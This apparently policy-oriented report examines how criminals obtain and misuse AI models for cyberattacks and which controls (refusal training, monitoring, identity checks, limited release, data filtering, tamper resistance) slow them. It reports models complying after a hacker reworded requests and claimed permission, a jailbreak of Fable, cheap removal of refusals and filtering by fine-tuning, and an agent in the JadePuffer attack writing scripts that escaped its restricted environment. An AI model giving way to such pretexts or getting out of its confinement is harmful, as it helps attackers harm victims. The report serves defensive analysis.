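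*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Symantec learned all this because the operators sent their complete instructions to one of its decoys, expecting a real model to carry them out. The decoy never ran the tools, so the instructions show what the operators wanted the agent to do but not whether it works. The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests, but most were automated searches for open servers or attempts to use stolen keys. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* gives better evidence that the idea is spreading. It reports that three separate operators tried to run hacking tools on Zenity's decoys between March and May 2026.

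Hijacked servers are more valuable to criminals when they are gateways that pass requests on to a company's paid accounts, because these can give access to closed models. Hijacking a server that runs a model itself usually doesn't give access to the best models. The model is probably an open-weight one that criminals could download anyway, so they mainly save on hardware.

The attacker also can't tell who is watching. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy that someone found and offered to others as a "free" model. A user's coding agent then connected to the decoy and sent it the agent's session history and details of the user's files.

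### Models limited to selected users

Some of the most capable models aren't sold to the public. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave only selected organizations access because of the model's hacking ability. A small group from a private chat channel that tracks unreleased models gained access that same day.

One member of a Discord group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg. The group used his access and guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits, which hackers had learned by stealing data from Mercor, an AI training startup. It then used the model regularly. The group still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg published the story on April 21, according to *Claude Mythos Accessed By Discord Group For 2 Weeks Before Anthropic Noticed*.

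The members reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. That appears to be their own account, though they showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. This may be the same incident as the one described in the section on theft, in which contractors used a flaw to get an access key to Mythos Preview.

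The hobbyists needed an insider, but not money or great hacking skill. A ransomware group could try to bribe an insider, and two weeks of access could make the bribe worthwhile. GLM-5.3 took at most two days to produce each of its Firefox exploits, and a stronger model might find flaws that stayed useful long after the group had lost access. But a gang's requests would probably look more suspicious than the hobbyists' did, so it might get caught sooner.

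### What the provider can still do

How much a ban hurts a criminal depends on how long the job takes. If the provider is equally likely to close an account in any given hour, the chance that a job finishes first is

*P* = *e*^(−*h*/*m*),

where *h* is the length of the job and *m* is the average life of an account, both in hours. If accounts last a week on average, a one-hour job has a 99% chance of finishing and a 48-hour job has a 75% chance. If they last a day, the chances are 96% and 14%. No good figures exist for how long criminals' accounts survive, so these lifetimes are only examples. An agent that saves its notes elsewhere can also continue from another account, and some resellers switch between providers automatically.

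For criminals, the company's records are a more lasting problem than a ban. A banned user can open another account, but the company may keep the old requests and give them to the police, who can use them to link attacks. A stolen account hides the user's name but not the requests. Criminals who run their own model can delete their records.

Providers can also change a model or its safeguards at any time, which can stop a jailbreak from working. No one appears to have published a measurement of how long jailbreaks usually last, but this clearly varies, and some evidently still work after they are published. Zhang and colleagues tried four jailbreaks that researchers had already published and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. One scored 0.90 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while another scored only 0.02 on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

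The jailbreak that scored 0.90 on the official service scored about 0.67 through the resellers, so a method that works on the official service may work less well on resold access. Jailbreaks also take time to test, may produce less detailed answers, and raise the risk of a ban. Even an occasional refusal can interrupt the work of an agent that makes thousands of requests.

### Which jobs look innocent?

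A provider's powers matter much less when a request looks like ordinary work, and most of what Black Basta asked ChatGPT to do would not have stood out.

| Job | Similar honest work | What could reveal the crime |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or translating a message | Office work | Very little |
| Fixing a program | Software development | Code that is obviously malware |
| Researching a company | Sales | A list of companies that later become victims |
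| Sorting stolen files | Legal review | The victim's name and private data |
| Negotiating a ransom | Ordinary business negotiation | The demand itself |
| Developing an exploit | Security testing | The target, or a ban on such requests |
| Attacking a network with an agent | Security testing | Many steps against a network the user can't prove it may test |

The first three jobs are hard to stop because blocking them would also block many honest customers. Sorting stolen files looks harmless at first, but uploading them gives the provider a copy of the evidence. A careful group would have good reason to sort them on its own machine, as members of The Gentlemen discussed doing.

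Providers are most likely to refuse requests to find or exploit security flaws, which is where newer models help most. The most innocent-looking tasks, such as office work, gain the least from a newer model. A group could therefore use commercial accounts for office work and an open-weight model for its attacks.

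## What have criminals done with AI so far?

Reports on how criminals use AI cover different criminals at different times and don't all mean the same thing by "using AI", so they can seem contradictory. Researchers who read crime forums found that AI had hardly changed hacking by mid-2026. But Anthropic has described individual criminals using AI agents to steal from many organizations at once, and CBS News reported in October 2026 that AI was linked to 84% of ransomware attacks.

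### What forum members say

Hughes and colleagues searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's database of forum posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They excluded threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 threads through December 10, 2025. This count is a poor measure of criminals' interest in AI because words like "model" also appear in many unrelated threads.

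Two researchers then closely analyzed 3,203 of the threads. They chose 600 by random sampling, 300 spread across forums and dates and 300 across topics. An open-weight model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about programming or hacking with AI, though about a fifth of these turned out to be irrelevant. The random threads were an important check because the model's picks alone would have made AI programming look far more common on the forums than it was.

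The researchers found no credible account of a forum member using AI to find a new software flaw or to make malware meaningfully better. Skilled programmers said AI saved them time, but beginners couldn't spot its mistakes and did better with ready-made scripts. AI had made more difference to low-paid fraud, such as websites that exist only to earn advertising money, social media bots and romance scams, though some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to chatbots.

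The researchers later took a new sample that ran to July 10, 2026, and read 575 of its 175,290 threads. If the two samples cover the same forums, the number of matching threads rose from about 2,600 a month to about 11,000 a month in 2026. Large numbers of members had started using Claude for programming, much as ordinary programmers had, but mostly for routine code. They used agents mainly for dull administrative work. Many members announced that they had finished a project with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

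Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were transforming hacking, people would be selling AI hacking tools and guides on the forums they studied. This is a good argument about beginners and anyone who sells to them, but it is much weaker for closed groups, because the study covers only forums that anyone can join. The researchers also acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Telegram and Discord.

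### What Anthropic has seen

An AI company can see what its users ask for, including users who never post on a forum. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services. The agent helped him break in, choose which files to take and decide how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000.

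Anthropic has also analyzed 832 accounts it banned. The share it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% over the period studied. The increase is too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that criminals became more dangerous. Anthropic may have become better at catching serious offenders, or minor ones may have moved to other models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays.

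- One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for access keys that programmers had left inside.
- Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all of the work.
- In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

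The people behind these attacks often didn't understand the systems they had entered. They gave an agent a general goal, such as finding customer data, and let it work out how to do it. They also stole victims' AI access keys and used them for more attacks. They used one key for about three weeks.

A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 tried to get an unreleased Claude model. He had previously attacked hotel booking and financial companies, and had sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for data from one victim. He then tricked an AI supplier's automated testing system into handing over its access keys, and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. He tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all of them failed. His attempt is direct evidence that at least one profit-seeking criminal thinks a model more advanced than the public ones is worth serious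 effort.

In all these cases people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step of several of the most serious attacks, so an agent's level of autonomy does not reliably indicate how much harm an attack caused.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. It also tries to judge uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, but it has no comparable attackers without AI to measure against. It doesn't report whether any of the extortion victims paid. It sees only its own users, so it misses criminals who run open-weight models or use a competitor's service.

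Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish its conclusion that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between state hackers and criminals. Suspected spies did the most technically ambitious work in its report. AI agents working for a Russian group rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it, and a Chinese-speaking group's agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The extortionists mostly relied on stolen keys and passwords, but they may not have needed anything more advanced. Advanced work isn't limited to states, since a lone political hacker developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software.

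### Did JadePuffer work without people?

JadePuffer, an extortion operation, is the best-known case of an agent carrying out most of an attack. Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* reports that the security company Sysdig described it in July 2026 as the first ransomware operation "driven end-to-end" by a language model. Lyne and MacColl said it still needed a person to direct it.

The agent entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords, moved to a separate database server, encrypted a database and destroyed data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* reports that the agent retried steps that had failed. Sysdig concluded partly from this that a model was running the attack, since a fixed script would normally have stopped or repeated the same mistake.

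"End-to-end" overstates what the agent did, though. The main password for the database came from an earlier, separate break-in, according to Callahan of the news site Forkast. Somebody also had to set up the agent and its servers, and presumably be ready to collect a ransom. The agent apparently did everything in between, which is still a large share of an affiliate's usual work.

JadePuffer soon returned to the same Langflow server with a new program called ENCFORGE, which encrypts about 180 types of file, many of them used to store AI models and training data. Sysdig linked the two attacks because both used the same contact address for the ransom. According to *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026), when ENCFORGE failed to download, the agent wrote six scripts in five minutes and 24 seconds, and the last one worked. The scripts included a way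 out of the restricted environment in which Langflow was running.

JadePuffer looks less impressive as a business. ENCFORGE can't steal data, and the operation has no leak site, so a victim with good backups has little reason to pay. Sysdig estimates that retraining a destroyed model would cost $75,000 to $500,000, which limits what most victims would pay to get one back. The flaw in Langflow had been public for more than a year. The server was still open to attack after the first break-in, so it was either badly neglected or a decoy. The agent's success there is weak evidence of how it would do against a well-defended company.

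### What happened in the 3AM school attack?

In September 2026, an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group attacked a school in the UK and used ordinary Windows tools to reach other schools. The security company Bitdefender concluded that a person and an AI model had shared the work, according to *3AM Hits European Schools* by Baciu, a Bitdefender employee.

The main evidence is timing. On September 13 the attacker ran a command that failed, then ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker tried a version with one small change 49 seconds after that, and a complete rewrite for a different, older Windows tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite than for a small correction, but the delays across nine retries were all between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the command had changed. Before the retries began, the attacker's commands were simpler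 and came two to sixteen minutes apart, about the pace of someone reading the results and deciding what to do next.

The commands also looked AI-generated. Scripts had numbered revisions and labeled their own output. One tried to connect to the school's backup software in a way that didn't match the manufacturer's instructions, a mistake typical of a model writing code without consulting the documentation.

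The table summarizes who probably did what in both attacks.

| Attack | Step | Who probably did it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JadePuffer | Getting the main database password | Unknown | It came from an earlier break-in |
| JadePuffer | Searching the server, reaching the database and encrypting it | A model | It changed its approach when steps failed |
| JadePuffer | Setting up the operation and collecting money | A person | An assumption, since nobody saw this part |
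| 3AM | Choosing the next task | A person | Gaps of two to sixteen minutes |
| 3AM | Fixing failed commands | A model | Retries took about as long whatever the change |
| 3AM | Connecting the schools' networks | A model, at least partly | Repetitive work that involved reading errors and trying again |

Bitdefender calls the last of these an interpretation rather than a finding. It never had access to the attacker's computer, so it doesn't know which model the attacker used. It also can't rule out that a person was copying error messages into a chatbot and pasting the answers back. Nine retries is a small sample, and an experienced attacker might have had the rewritten command ready. The different kinds of evidence together make some use of AI very likely, but they don't establish that an agent was working by itself.

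### Where does the 84% figure come from?

Semperis asked IT and security staff about attacks on their organizations for its *Ransomware Risk Report*, and says that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". CBS News reported the same figure in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, citing the 2026 edition of an annual survey.

This definition could cover anything from an agent that ran a whole attack to a scam email that a chatbot had corrected. It may not even require the attacker to use AI. Semperis reports separately that 40% of respondents suffered an "AI-based" attack and that 44% of victims said attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems. A criminal who abuses a company's badly protected chatbot doesn't need a model of his own. The two figures add up to exactly 84%, so the headline figure may combine the two groups. But the percentages seem to describe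 slightly different sets of people, so the match could be a coincidence.

It is also unclear whether the 84% refers to attacks or victims. Semperis and the CBS headline refer to attacks, but the CBS article says 84% of surveyed victims experienced such attacks. The difference matters because 69% of respondents said attackers had targeted them more than once in a year. If every victim suffered three separate attacks and only 46% of attacks involved AI, 84% of victims would still experience at least one attack that did.

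Some of the survey's other results are hard to believe. It found that 19% of ransomware victims had experienced a physical intrusion by the attackers. At that rate, almost 1,200 of the 6,256 victims whom Flashpoint counted on leak sites in the first half of 2026 would have experienced one. Respondents may have understood the questions loosely, or the sample may be unusual.

A year earlier, Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) reported a similar claim from an MIT Sloan paper, that AI was used in 80.8% of 2,811 ransomware cases, including attacks by Black Basta and BlackCat. Black Basta did use ChatGPT, but mostly for small jobs. MIT took the paper down after security researchers criticized it.

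Victims are also poorly placed to judge AI's role in an attack. In a survey by the email security company Proofpoint, about two-thirds of victims said AI had made the attack on them more effective (Palmer, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*). But Bitdefender had a detailed record of the 3AM attacker's commands and still couldn't say exactly how AI was involved. Most victims know much less and can't compare the attack with what would have happened without AI, so these surveys are better evidence of what victims believe than of what criminals did.

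### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Official warnings and security companies' case counts are stronger evidence that something changed in autumn 2026. On November 24, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

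Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than 7 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches reportedly involved AI, though the counts don't show how many. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

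Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance companies about what some in the industry call "Black October" (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026).

| Company | Reported change | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint | Five times as many | Regular customers' calls for response teams |
| Wiz | Three times as many | Requests to investigate suspected breaches |
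| Sygnia | Three times as many | Attacks |
| Cisco | More than twice as many | Incidents, against its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | Incidents |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Up about two-thirds | Incidents or critical cases |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | Incidents |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% | Incidents |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | Incidents |
| Sophos, Huntress | No change | Incidents |

The median result among these 13 companies is a rise of about two-thirds. The three largest increases are probably the least representative, and two of them count requests for help instead of confirmed attacks. On October 29, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. Each of them presumably called other companies, so the same attack could appear in several companies' figures. Some callers may not have suffered a break-in, since *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*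 (Sabin, 2026) reports that defenders were also dealing with false alarms. But a company with no spare staff can't take on more cases, so its count may understate the rise.

The companies' figures are good evidence that attacks increased, but they don't measure how much of the increase AI caused. The companies mostly infer AI's contribution from the timing and from individual cases. The timing is suggestive, because the rise began within weeks of the August release of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own. But criminals were already running successful attacks with Claude before then, so GLM-5.3 can't be the whole explanation. Rapid7 described its own increase as part of a year-long climb.

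The attackers also may not all have been criminals working for profit, because some of the targets were governments, which spies and political hackers attack too. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the British prime minister said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI, and that Canada's government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure.

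In the largest theft of the period, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost $6 billion on October 29, seven times what Chainalysis traced to all ransomware groups in 2025. Reuters doesn't identify the thieves or report what AI contributed. If the thieves are an independent gang, they have far more to spend on AI than any ransomware group, at least until police or tracing companies find the money.

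### Why do the accounts differ?

Timing probably explains much of the difference between these findings. The security company Malwarebytes concluded that attacks by people at a keyboard "still dominated" in 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026). The forum researchers' update ended on July 10, 2026, days after the first reports on JadePuffer and about two months before the rise the NCSC described. Their finding was probably right for the people they studied at the time, but it doesn't cover October.

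The observers also watched different people. Most forum members are beginners or small-time fraudsters, while the criminals in Anthropic's report already knew how to steal data and make money from it. The attackers who didn't understand their victims' systems are consistent with the forum finding that AI does little for beginners. They lacked knowledge of a particular company's software, which an agent can work out quickly, whereas most forum beginners don't know what to steal or how to sell it or use it for extortion.

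Much of the remaining gap comes from differing definitions. Baciu distinguishes between attacks in which AI writes the malware, those in which it helps programmers build their tools faster, and those in which it carries out the break-in itself. Hughes and colleagues found plenty of AI-assisted programming but almost no use of agents for hacking. Semperis counts all of these uses and more. By the broadest definition, most ransomware attacks may well involve AI by now, since most office work does. There are still few publicly documented cases in which an agent carried out most of a criminal break-in.

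Semperis and Proofpoint also make claims that support the case for their own products. Semperis sells protection for the systems that manage employees' logins, and reports that 87% of attacks compromised those systems. Proofpoint sells email security, and its chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, said that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but has improved the attacks that lead to it, such as convincing phishing emails, according to Greenberg of the news site Digit.

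Anthropic's interests are more mixed, because reports of misuse embarrass it but also advertise how capable its models are and how carefully it watches them. It reports no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credits the models' safeguards. That may be true, but it is also what the company would most like customers and regulators to believe. The forum researchers sell nothing, but they aren't neutral. Collier had argued for years that people exaggerate cybercriminals' skill, and the study's main advice to policymakers is "don't panic".

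The most informative evidence therefore goes against its source's interests. Sophos and Huntress, which sell protection against attacks, both reported that incident counts were flat in October. The forum researchers, despite their skepticism, reported that use of AI for programming grew rapidly in 2026.

### More attacks or better ones?

AI could increase criminals' income by helping them attack more victims or by helping them get more from each one. A group's income from ransoms is

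*R* = *N* · *q* · *v*,

where *N* is the number of victims, *q* is the share who pay and *v* is the average payment. More attacks raise *N*. Better attacks might raise *q* or *v*, for instance by reaching companies with stronger defenses or finding more damaging files.

So far, there is much better evidence for more attacks than for more severe or novel ones. Rapid7 recorded 41% more incidents, while the number of severe ones stayed level. Neither JadePuffer nor the 3AM affiliate used a new technique to break in, and Anthropic found that its cases involved familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and missing security updates. Anthropic argues that agents make each attack cheaper, so victims who were not worth the trouble before become profitable.

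There are also some signs that attacks have improved. Sophos handled no more incidents than a year earlier, but each took about 23% more billed hours on average. Faster attacks are also more effective if they leave defenders too little time to respond. For example, a company that checks its security alerts once a day won't stop an intruder who takes full control in three hours.

Total ransoms barely changed in 2025, so if attackers really had 50% more victims that year, their average income per victim, *q* · *v*, fell by about a third. Nobody knows yet whether the autumn 2026 attacks were profitable.

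Some groups can't keep up with the victims they already have. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters about an American company that agreed to pay a ransom in October. When it tried to send the money, the criminals replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." The reply fits Lyne and MacColl's view that access to victims doesn't limit ransomware income.

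## Which controls on AI models hold criminals back?

The attackers behind the autumn 2026 rise reportedly used cheap open-weight models or commercial ones through resold access. Controls on AI models can hold such attackers back by making those options worse or keeping better models out of their reach.

### A test for each control

Four questions help to judge a control:

- What does getting round it cost, compared with the profit at stake?
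- Does it affect many criminals at once?
- Can someone improve it after criminals find a weakness?
- Which route do criminals take instead, and how much worse is that route?

Suppose a route to AI is worth *V*₁ a year to a group, the next-best route is worth *V*₂, and getting round the control costs *c* a year. The group will either pay *c* or switch routes, whichever is cheaper, so the control costs it

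min(*c*, *V*₁ − *V*₂).

The AI tool in the earlier examples, which slightly raised the share of victims who pay, was worth $1.2 million a year to the core group. If a free open-weight model gave the group three-quarters of that gain, a ban that completely shut it out of commercial services would cost it only $300,000 a year. If the group could get around the ban by buying enough resold accounts for $72,000 a year, the ban would cost it only that amount.

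Controls on commercial models therefore become less useful as open-weight models improve. A control that made every open-weight model worse at hacking would make all the other controls more useful.

The table rates eight controls against the four routes to a capable model.

| Control | Training a model | Stealing one | Modifying an open-weight one | Using a commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
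| Refusal training | No effect | A thief can remove it | Users can remove it | Slows some hacking requests |
| Monitoring and bans | Hinder distillation | No effect | No effect | Interrupt long attacks and leave records |
| Identity checks | Hinder distillation | No effect | No effect | Make accounts dearer |
| Limited release | Delays distillation | Little effect | Little effect | Strong, unless an insider helps |
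| Weight security | No effect | Strong | No effect | No effect |
| Removing dangerous training data | No effect | Only if closed developers do it | Small so far | Only if closed developers do it |
| Tamper-resistant weights | No effect | Little effect | Cheap to undo so far | No effect |
| Checks by cloud providers | Strong | Some, since a thief needs servers | Some for large models, none for small ones | No effect |

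### Refusals and monitoring

Refusal training barely slows anyone who has a model's weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine ways of altering 21 open-weight models, including five with extra defenses against such changes. They tested 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and counted only results where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. They rated answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), and every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it.

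Users of a closed model can't alter it, but they can sometimes get past its refusals by rewording their requests. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down the request and insisted that he had permission to test the network, and the model then helped him.

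Developers have tightened their safeguards since then, as SaferAI found when it tried to test Claude Opus 4.7. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the company passed suspicious requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. A criminal whose request is passed on this way loses only the capabilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks.

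The stricter safeguards could also be bypassed. On June 12, Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak in Fable, and the government responded with export controls that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule too complex to follow and took Fable and Mythos offline for everyone. It has since released newer versions of Fable. A developer can take a closed model offline, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

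Monitoring can catch misuse that refusals miss, because it can look at a whole series of requests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested probes, small detectors that read the numbers a model computes while it works. Probes trained on simulated attacks did almost as well on attacks with real tools. Adding data from real use and outside suppliers helped all three probes spot harm in new examples from those sources. A company with many customers can therefore keep improving its detectors as criminals change their methods.

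A ban affects one account at a time, however, and resold accounts cost little.

### Identity checks

Bans work better if a banned user can't easily come back. Callahan reports that the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts Anthropic blamed on Chinese AI companies made 16 million exchanges, or about 670 each. A gang has far fewer staff than those companies, but it also needs far fewer accounts, and it can use stolen ones whose owners have already passed any check.

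Checks on every customer would therefore mostly stop careless criminals and make accounts more expensive for the rest. A stricter check on the few customers who need help with hacking looks more promising. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a Cyber Verification Program that lets security professionals do legitimate work without some of the usual safeguards. With such a program, a company can refuse to help anyone else develop exploits without losing its honest security customers. The program also gives the company evidence of who the user is and why they want to attack a network, which monitoring often does not provide.

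Vetting could miss criminals who work in the security industry. Goldberg, Martin and Martino worked for legitimate security firms while they attacked companies with BlackCat's ransomware, and they might well have passed vetting. Thieves could also take over a verified account, but there would be far fewer such accounts to steal, and the company could watch each one more closely.

### Limited release and weight security

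Releasing a model to only a few users shuts out nearly all criminals. The criminal called GTG-50020, for example, never reached the unreleased model he wanted. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners instead of selling it to the public, but hobbyists still got into it with a contractor's help.

The restriction "only buys time", according to the online journal Just Security, because other companies will develop similar models. Its value depends on what defenders do with that time. By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

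Anthropic chose these examples, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If that is right, withholding Mythos does little to hold criminals back. But in CAISI's tests, Mythos had a clear lead in turning flaws into working attacks, which is probably the more valuable skill for a criminal.

There is also a dispute over how dangerous the flaws are. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 published flaws that Anthropic had found, of which attackers had exploited two. That is under 0.5%, compared with a historical rate of 5% to 6% for discovered flaws, according to Just Security. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, uses the figure to question the project's warnings. The low rate could equally mean that flaws were fixed before attackers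 could exploit them, or that many had been public for too short a time.

Limited release fails if someone steals the model's weights. Protection at RAND's security level 3 would probably stop a ransomware group, and a serious attempt could cost the group more than the model is worth to it. A developer can strengthen its defenses after a failed attempt, but doing so after a successful theft doesn't recover the stolen weights.

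### Removing dangerous material from training data

Most criminals can fall back on open-weight models, so a control that worked on them would be especially valuable. Moonshot tried one with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing security-related material from two later stages of training while keeping general programming tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to build an exploit that could run arbitrary code.

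A version trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. Removing the material therefore doubled the failure rate, but it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

The effect on criminals is probably smaller still, because they can choose another model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, scored 85.7% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). That is 4.8 percentage points below the version that Moonshot held back, so one developer's restraint does little unless the others join in.

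All these scores come from Moonshot's own test, but a government test also found that the model still had plenty of skill. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

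So much skill probably survived partly because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, which had already finished its original training, and partly because programming and hacking overlap. The overlap may not be complete, though. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) found that extra training in programming made some models better at hacking contests and others much worse, depending on whether the examples taught the right kind of reasoning. A developer that removed security material from the start might therefore achieve more than Moonshot did.

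The best evidence on filtering training text from the start comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A program searched every document for a list of warning words. In one version, the researchers removed every document with at least two matches, about 8% of the original training text. In another, a small model checked the flagged documents in the text for a later stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing, and the models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

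The filtered models had little knowledge of the removed topics and withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million fragments of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had usually failed after a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers gave it to them. This is a serious weakness of filtering as a control on hacking agents, which routinely read manuals and reports of known flaws while they work.

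### How long does tamper resistance last?

Running ten thousand training steps is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filtering would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. In their own experiments on protein models, recovering the lost ability cost at most about $80, even for the largest model.

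Some newer methods go beyond leaving material out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training text and then used some of them to push the model the wrong way. After every 50 normal training steps, they moved each weight *w* in the direction that increased the error *L* on medical text, roughly

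*w* ← *w* + *c* · *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *η* is the normal step size and *c* makes the push stronger.

For a model with about a billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million fragments of medical text to undo the treatment, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. The treatment hardly reduced the model's general ability. However, at six operations per weight for each fragment, one data-center chip can process 2.09 million fragments in less than a minute.

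Undoing the treatment would cost more on larger models. At all four sizes that Glarou and Jaggi tested, it took 0.01% to 0.02% as much text as the original training. If that share held for a model like DeepSeek's V3, an attacker would need around two billion fragments of text and about $1,000 worth of computing. Getting the text could be harder than paying for the computing. The estimate extrapolates a very long way from small models, and "undoing" here means predicting medical text as well as an unfiltered model does. On medical questions, the treated models still did worse than filtered ones after much more fine-tuning.

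Two other studies differ somewhat on how much to trust filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering lasts longer than methods for removing knowledge from a model after training, and that its advantage grows with model size. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined O'Brien and colleagues' models and found that rewriting some of the weights, without changing a model's answers, could alter which model relearned the material fastest. Slow relearning in one test may therefore reflect the attacker's method as much as the missing knowledge.

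Developers' own claims also warrant caution. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that developers often reported that their defenses withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defenses lasted only several hundred when outsiders attacked them.

Filtering could work differently for hacking than for medicine, because hacking is a skill as well as a body of facts. If filtering left a model unable to carry out attacks, a gang would have to teach it through practice, which can cost millions of dollars when the model rarely succeeds. OpenAI tested something similar before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it on hacking challenges to make it as dangerous as they could, but it still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. A gang would probably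 have done no better. But K3.1 Pro already solves most of Moonshot's exploit tasks, so a gang would have little left to teach it.

### Checks by cloud providers

Training a model the size of V3 takes about 2,000 chips for two months, and a cloud company could reasonably ask any customer wanting that many to identify themselves and say what they are building. This check would affect few honest customers, but also few criminals, because downloading a model is much cheaper than training one.

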